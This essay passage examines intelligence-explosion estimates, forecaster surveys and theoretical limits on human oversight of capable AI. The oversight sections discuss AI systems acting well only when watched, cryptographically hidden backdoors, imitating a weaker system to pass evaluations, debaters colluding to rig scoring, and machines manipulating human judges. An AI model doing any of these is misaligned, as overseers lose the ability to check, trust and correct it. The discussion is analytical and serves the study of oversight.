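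The data behind these estimates are poor, however. Epoch measured research effort by counting the researchers in each field, although researchers vary in ability and depend on computers as well as on each other. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show estimates for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and warn that the measures of both research and progress are very imperfect. Later work adds little independent support. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent, but they draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates as the earlier report.

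### Not enough computers to go round

A million automated researchers could propose far more experiments than their company has chips to run. Testing most ideas about AI requires training a system, which takes a lot of computing. According to an estimate that Cunningham and co-authors cite, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If research needs both ideas and experiments, and only the ideas become plentiful, progress might barely speed up.

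Eth and Davidson take this seriously, along with the fact that training a new system can take months. They reply that better software also reduces the computing needed for experiments and training. If engineers find a way to train a system with half the computing, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. That works well as long as small experiments show what large systems will do. If a method shows its value only in the largest systems, every test of it needs a lot of computing.

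There is some evidence that this happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms had helped large systems considerably more than small ones. In the extreme case, an algorithm is useless until someone has enough chips to exploit it, and a leap in software without more hardware would achieve little. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers had good reason to look for methods suited to large systems because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find methods suited to the ones they had.

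Direct attempts to measure how well ideas can replace experiments have been inconclusive. But runaway growth may not have to come from software alone. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further feedback loops, in which AI systems design better chips and then automate the factories that make them. These loops take longer because the factories have to be built, but they would relieve the shortage of computing power.

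### Why the loop was not yet self-sustaining in 2026

All these estimates of r describe a future in which machines do all the research. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and his co-authors asked how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. That happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

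1. **The return to research.** This is r again. The efficiency of AI algorithms was roughly tripling each year, and so were the inputs to research, which gives a value of about 1.
2. **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the percentage increase in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests.
3. **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Multiplying a system's effective computing power by 2.7 raises its score on the index by about 6.5 points.

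The product exceeds 1 if the second number is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no one had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, a little over half of what the loop needs to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

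Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The result also depends on r being about 1. If r were 1.4, as for computer vision, the threshold would fall to 11 percent, still above the estimated 9 percent. If r were 2.4, the top of the range for computer vision, the threshold would be about 6 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The loop is therefore probably not yet self-sustaining, but these figures do not rule it out.

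It might also be hard to notice when the loop becomes strong enough for gains to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like epidemiologists' count of the people each patient infects. Gains compound if each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Yudkowsky had used the same idea in 2007, with a nuclear chain reaction as his example. The number can pass 1 at any level of ability, and before anyone sees progress speed up, just as an epidemic can be growing when it has only a dozen cases. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, if companies are spending more.

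An acceleration might affect only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in work that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, than in the economy as a whole. Chalmers had left open whether an ability that amplifies itself would also improve the abilities people care about. AI systems could become far better at making AI more efficient while having little effect on hospitals or building sites.

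### Looking for a singularity in the economy

Robin Hanson, Vinge's critic in the 1998 debate, looked for earlier accelerations in the growth of the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years, whereas von Foerster had fitted a single hyperbola to population. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years once industry had fully replaced farming.

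Each change made growth between 100 and 250 times faster. If another change of that size followed the industrial era, the economy would double every week or two. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that this could happen within a century, because output had grown a few hundredfold in each earlier period before the next began.

This weakens Thorstad's first objection, since a hundredfold jump in the growth rate now has precedent. But it doesn't support an infinity point, because growth settles at a new steady rate after each jump. Hanson also has only two jumps to work with, which are a poor guide to when another will happen, and the figures for the first depend on guesses about Stone Age population.

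William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether the next jump was already under way. He started from the fact that firms can keep adding computers, while the number of workers grows slowly. If computers can easily replace workers, firms will use more and more computers as they get cheaper, and growth will accelerate. If firms need both, the shortage of workers will limit growth.

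The two cases should look different in economic statistics long before any explosion. In the first, the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software) should receive a growing share of income, information technology should make up a growing share of that capital, and productivity should rise faster each decade. Nordhaus found the first two signs in American data, but they were changing so slowly that the acceleration would be about a century away. Productivity growth was not speeding up, and most of his other tests were also negative, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

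His data come from before companies began using language models on a large scale, but a newer survey supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These are sensible tests for an acceleration that spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, but they would give little warning of one that began inside an AI company and took eight months.

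## Can people monitor a more capable machine? The theoretical arguments

An intelligence explosion would be less frightening if people could follow what the machines were doing and stop them when necessary. Many writers think human oversight must fail once machines pass some level of ability. Vinge argued for a version of this with his analogy of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) instead offers a mathematical proof, based on a 1936 result of Turing's.

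### The harm-checking problem

Alfonseca and his co-authors imagine a checker called Harm(R, D). It takes a program R and its input D, and returns yes if running R on D would harm people and no otherwise. A second program then blocks R whenever the result is yes. The checker must always finish, never make a mistake, and work for every program anyone could write.

Turing had shown a similar result, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a halt-checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the halt-checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The halt-checker gets this program wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

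The proof about harm builds on this:

1. Take any program T and an input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. So a perfect harm-checker could tell us whether T stops, by checking HaltHarm.
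5. No program can tell us that for every T, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T could search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds an exception. Computers have searched past a billion billion without finding one, but nobody has proved the conjecture. To classify this version of HaltHarm correctly, the harm-checker would have to settle a problem that mathematicians have been unable to solve since 1742.

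Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and that it can take harmful actions. They conclude that no single procedure can correctly decide in every case whether to let the machine act. They accept that approximate methods might work with a small error rate, and that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. But they doubt that people could have the same confidence in a machine that takes the state of the world as its input.

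### Why the theorem sets no threshold

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, although a superintelligence would be harder to predict in many ways. T can be short enough to fit on a postcard. One of the paper's examples is the "busy beaver", the simple computer that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all those with the same number of internal states. When the paper came out, the five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to prove that about forty other five-state machines run forever.

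The busy beaver problem also shows that people can settle particular cases even though no method works for machines of every size. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished classifying the five-state machines and confirmed the record. The collaborators needed only methods that worked for five-state machines.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made the same distinction in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what that program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design even a very capable system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

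A checker can also be useful without answering every question. If it can return "don't know", its operators can block any program that gets this answer. They would block the Goldbach program because it contains an instruction to open the floodgates, and they wouldn't need to settle the conjecture first. In the forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, one commenter mentions the programming languages Idris and Coq, in which every program that passes an automatic check is certain to stop. Such a check also rejects some harmless and useful programs.

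This reply removes the mathematical impossibility, but checking an AI system remains difficult. A program that is guaranteed to stop can still give bad advice. The theorem assumes a definition of "harm" that a program can check, and nobody has yet written one precise enough. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have consequences their designers never intended.

Alfonseca and his co-authors also claim that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost every question about the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem doesn't in general show that it's impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, moral or contained. The proof about HaltHarm uses the halting problem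 directly, without Rice's theorem.

Real computers have finite memories, so in principle a checker could follow one until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. But 300 bits of memory, enough for a short line of text, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking a real machine this way is therefore logically possible but can take an enormous amount of computation.

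Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people could in principle verify one fixed system at one moment. He argues that if the system can change itself, no algorithm can always tell whether it will still be safe after the next change. This result too is about every possible change, so operators could still allow only changes that come with a proof they can check. They would have to reject some good changes, and self-improvement might be much slower. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor, but this follows only if a checker has to be as capable as the system it checks.

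### Yampolskiy's four kinds of difficulty

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues on broader grounds that people can't fully monitor advanced AI. He defines monitorability as the ability to observe, understand and predict a system's behaviour, so as to identify advanced abilities and unsafe effects and intervene before they occur. By this definition, people can't fully monitor a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The spectators at Deep Blue's match could not fully monitor the game, although they saw every move. This makes his conclusion easier to defend than it sounds, and less alarming. He gives dozens of reasons for it, most of which concern speed, volume, opacity or emergent abilities.

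Computers can act in thousandths of a second or less, while a person takes about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. Wiener raised this problem in 1960. Yampolskiy mentions flash crashes, in which trading programs can send prices plunging before anyone can step in. He also expects that testing a new system thoroughly may come to take much longer than training it. Operators can mostly deal with the difference in speed by slowing the machine to their own pace, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that this gives up some of the system's value. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which are attractive mainly because they work on their own. Speed becomes a strict limit only when a machine could do irreversible harm before anyone reacts.

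The number of AI agents also makes monitoring harder. Yampolskiy imagines trillions of them, and with one trillion, each person on Earth would have to watch about 120. But people can check a random sample instead. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful action, whether the agents take a million actions a day or a trillion. Sampling works badly for rare disasters, though. If one action in a billion is catastrophic, inspectors would need to check about three billion to have the same chance of seeing one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests restricting what agents can do without further authorisation, so that reviewers can concentrate on the most important decisions.

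The third difficulty is opacity, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers that don't come with explanations. Better research tools might reduce it, but Yampolskiy also cites a result that would be much harder to get around. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a model, a secret way of changing its answer by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find the backdoor in some kinds of model, even with full access to the code. This is close to a limit in principle, but it concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden.

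A machine might also hide its intentions by behaving well only when it detects that it is being watched, as Volkswagen's engines did in emissions tests. Yampolskiy quotes the writer Alexey Turchin's reply that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them. Anyone who could read its thoughts at that moment would see the decision. This works only if people can read the thoughts, though not necessarily right away. If operators keep complete records, they can search them again years later with better tools, but the harm may have happened by then.

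Emergent abilities are ones that a system develops without anyone having planned them. Yampolskiy writes that emergent properties "cannot be pre-detected" by definition, but that doesn't establish how many dangerous abilities are emergent in this sense. Some researchers argue that smaller models already show the beginnings of such abilities, which would give people some warning. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with abilities that nobody tests for. That is a fair point, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, far too many to test, and any of them might reveal something new. This limits prediction, but people can still notice an unexpected ability when it first appears, which is good enough unless its first use is a disaster.

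Tests can show that a system has an ability, but they can't show that it lacks one unless the system cooperates. For example, someone who sees only the moves can't distinguish a beginner from a grandmaster who plays exactly like one. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, tries to make this limitation precise, and argues that no evaluator who relies on behaviour alone can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker system. This is a limit in principle, but a more capable evaluator would face it too, so it doesn't imply that oversight fails when machines overtake people.

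### Checking can be easier than producing

Yampolskiy writes that people can monitor and assess only what they can comprehend. But people can often check a machine's answer without understanding how the machine found it.

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. He can try each prime number in turn, and will find 83 on the twenty-third attempt. If a machine gives him the answer, 83 × 97, he can check it with a single multiplication.

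As a number grows, the work of factoring it increases much faster than the work of checking the factors. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time. Each of the two factors has 125 digits, so multiplying them by hand takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions. A careful schoolchild could do this in a few days and would catch a wrong answer, no matter how capable or deceptive the machine that produced it was.

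Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problem, P and NP. A computer can solve any problem in P in "polynomial time", meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For any problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

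The answers to many important questions are hard to check. If someone points out a bug in a program, another programmer can usually confirm it, but nobody can show that a program has no bugs by pointing to one part of it. A chess program can recommend a move without being able to give a short proof that it is the best one. If a machine recommends an economic policy for the next forty years, people may have to wait that long to see whether it was right.

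### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to check answers to harder questions. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and only that system wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

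For example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed to a single point that is easy to check, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

A mathematical example shows how powerful debate could be. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 78,500. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers up to 10³⁰ the debate would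 take about 100 rounds, but a computer testing a billion numbers a second would need more than thirty trillion years to test them all.

Irving and his co-authors generalise this by replacing the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. In the table, q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
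|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, which includes NP |
| Both, for many rounds | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she can make a statement that Bob has no good reply to. With enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but any amount of time. PSPACE includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more, such as perfect play in board games of limited length. A weak judge can get correct answers from far more powerful machines if both sides play perfectly.

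### What a human judge would need

Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy, and give several reasons why it might not hold for people. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The result implies that debate works well once a judge is good enough, but nobody knows whether people are. One suggestion is to take a majority vote of several judges. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes each judge right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

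The judge must also be able to follow the last step of the argument. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, Alice and Bob might narrow their disagreement to one small inference, which the judge could check by logic alone without knowing what the terms mean. That is plausible for mathematics but less so for history or medicine, where a good judgment often combines many pieces of weak evidence. The debaters can argue about each piece in turn, but the judge may still not know how strongly the evidence as a whole supports a conclusion.

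Bob has to be able to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number has no factors, arguing that there are none in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number does have factors, but not where they are. If he has to guess which half contains the smallest factor, and guess again each time the range is halved, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. In this case he could show the judge the test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut. Beth Barnes and Christiano later called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

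The original result avoids this problem by assuming that an honest debater has enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces new forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The new forms also cover systems that behave partly at random. In the original version, Alice could choose the random outcomes to suit her case, like someone who claims to have tossed a hundred heads in a row and defends each toss as possible. These results make debate more practical, but they don't show that people are good judges.

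Finally, the debaters must be about equally capable and have opposing goals. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Training two copies of the same system against each other keeps them equally capable. But if they found a way to change the scoring so that both could win, neither would have a reason to expose the other's lies.

### One threshold or many

In theory, the limits of human oversight depend on the task, and the arguments don't support a single level of ability beyond which people can't oversee machines. Even if a machine were far more capable than any person, a schoolchild could check its factoring by multiplying the factors. If it ran a warehouse, people could still supervise it by limiting its speed and what it could do without permission, but this would take more of their time and delay more work as the machine did more. If it recommended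 a forty-year economic policy, they might have no good way to judge its advice, a problem they already have with human economists.

Even so, many kinds of oversight could fail together if they shared a weak point, most likely the human judge. Irving and his co-authors worry that a sufficiently capable system could talk a person into doing something dangerous. They propose keeping each statement short and relying on the other debater to expose the attempt. A machine that could reliably manipulate people despite such precautions could get around debates, inspections and requests for approval on almost any subject. People could still check arithmetic safely, but someone would have to decide what to do with the answer, and the machine could manipulate that person. None of the theorems establishes how capable a machine would have to be to do this, or whether any machine could.

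## Estimates in decades: recorded predictions and surveys of researchers

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each used their own judgment to date the arrival of superhuman machines, and many less famous people have made similar predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined how well such predictions do as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

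Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year to compare them. When someone gave a range, he took the middle, so Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 became 2017, 24 years after Vinge wrote it. Armstrong had to use judgment for phrases like "within thirty years," which could mean a range whose middle is 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away. He mentions in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own guess from 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed.

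Armstrong and Sotala found some truth in the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put the event 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). Such a date is convenient because it is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during the predictor's career. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that window, and experts often disagreed by fifty years.

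Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times were similar to those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that the newer predictions contained the same errors. The evidence is weak, because someone who predicts every year that AI is twenty years away will be wrong for decades and then right, and the correct prediction will have the same waiting time as the wrong ones.

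Kevin Kelly had proposed a different pattern, the Maes-Garreau law, in which people expect AI to arrive at the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22 percent) came within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, older people would predict shorter waits, typically about twenty years for a 60-year-old and fifty for a 30-year-old. But age and predicted wait have almost no correlation (−0.017) in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data.

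### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that they had misread their own spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who cited an expert could count as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

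Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the predictors did for a living.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who worked specifically on AGI seem to have expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about it, or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to choose to work on it.

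Something similar affects who makes predictions in public. AI Impacts found that people who predict publicly give earlier dates than comparable people who answer surveys. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2300 has little reason to announce it. A survey can include that person if the organisers invite everyone on a list and enough of them reply.

### Surveys from 1972 to 2024

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Turing and Good, ran one of the earliest surveys. In 1972 he asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. Their answers split about equally among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the middle answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human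 affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey on the future of AI, and 170 replied. They invited people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016).

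The mean was later than the median because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 3000, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2231. No early answer can offset the 3000, since the event can't happen in the past. The median is therefore the better summary, although it doesn't show how far apart the answers were.

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. Respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the strict sense, which covers every task and not just most jobs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by a different team, which questioned 296 researchers and also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents.

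The most recent survey round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the survey estimates a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042.

| Survey | Respondents | 50 percent date | Years ahead | Change in date from the row above |
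|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | 2022 | 50 | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 | 18 years later |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 21 years later |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 | 1 year earlier |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 1 year earlier |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years earlier |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

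The respondents in 2016 were different people from those in 2013 and were forecasting a more difficult event, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not show that researchers became more pessimistic about progress. The four AI Impacts rounds are easier to compare. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the first round to 18 in the last. Eight years of that drop were due to the time that passed between the two rounds, and the other 19 to an earlier forecast date.

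Most of that change happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. In those months OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, which probably persuaded many researchers that progress was faster than they had thought. But AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, so some of the change may come from surveying different people. It used the same six venues in 2024, and the date still became five years earlier. Publications differ slightly on the size of the 2023 change because Grace (2022) gave 2059 in her first summary of the 2022 answers, whereas Grace and colleagues later gave 2060 and so report a thirteen-year drop.

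AI Impacts calculates these dates from three points that each respondent gives, such as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. It fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year when the average reaches 50 percent. People often call these dates medians, but they are not the middle researcher's answer. If half the respondents were certain HLMI would arrive in 2030 and half were certain it would arrive in 2100, the average would reach 50 percent in 2030, a date that half of them would consider impossible.

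The December 2024 respondents had not seen the models released in 2025 or 2026. In a newer poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 22 percent thought AGI already existed, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. But the online sample was small, and the poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. A researcher could consistently expect AGI in this sense in 2030 and HLMI in 2042.

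### Every task by 2047, but every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. In 2023 the estimated date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for HLMI, although machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

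Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any one respondent was inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average, and the difference in wording must account for most of the gap.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what the world was supposed to look like between the two dates. For about two human generations, machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still be unable to do at least one occupation. He suspected that the respondents had not thought this through and were assuming that life would stay fairly normal.

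The dates for occupations have also moved erratically. The 2016 survey put the 50 percent date 122 years ahead, in 2138. The journal version of the 2023 paper, which Korzekwa co-wrote, gives 2164 for the 2022 survey, and Portfolio reports 2098 for 2024. The date for occupations thus moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, even though the date for tasks moved two years earlier. The occupations date then moved 66 years earlier in little more than two years. No discovery about surgery or lorry driving explains such large swings, which suggest that many respondents had only a vague answer in mind.

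A smaller change of wording also affects the estimates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking for the same forecast. Some respondents name the year by which an event has a given probability, and others give the probability that it will happen by a given year. In 2016 the first group's median answer was a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 40 years, but the second group's median answer for the same period was 30 percent. AI Impacts combines the two groups' answers, so its published date depends partly on how many people receive each version.

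In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Using the answers about both tasks and occupations, he puts the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. By this estimate, full automation is still unlikely in the late 2040s, the date headlines give for HLMI becoming more likely than not. The range summarizes the researchers' answers more fairly than a single year does, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction between their answers to the two questions.

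### What researchers expected to happen next

A few surveys have also asked what would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10 and 75 percent. Among the hundred most-cited authors, the medians were lower, at 5 and 50 percent.

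A straight line between the overall answers reaches 50 percent after about 19 years. Adding that to 2040, the date for the first milestone, gives a rough date of 2059 for superintelligence.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked directly about an intelligence explosion. It described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents then rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct. Their answers are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

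| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of them thought the argument was more likely wrong than right. Yet in the same survey the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The two results are compatible, because someone can expect a great acceleration without expecting it to take less than five years. Most of the researchers seem to have expected something closer to Vinge's soft takeoff than to his hard one.

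In the Cybernews poll ten years later, 26 percent of respondents thought recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21 percent expected it within two years. But the poll's definition, as Playtech reports it, only requires a system to help build a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human involvement. That could describe a coding assistant that helps engineers write its successor. A respondent could agree that this was already happening and still think an intelligence explosion was centuries away.

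### Who didn't answer

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. The response rate was 15 percent in 2023 and about 20 percent in 2016. The roughly nine in ten people who didn't reply in 2024 could in principle put the true median almost anywhere, so the accuracy of the survey's median depends on whether they think differently from the people who did.

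A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that its sample was skewed, because researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that the organisers paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit because the later questions annoyed them. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5 percent for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

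That is good evidence about the answers on risk, but not about the dates, which the known biases would tend to make too late. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier, but were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average. The organisers also think that researchers at the leading AI companies were under-represented in 2024, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its participants. If those researchers share their employers' public optimism, a full response would have given a date earlier than 2042.

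### Are AI researchers experts on the future?

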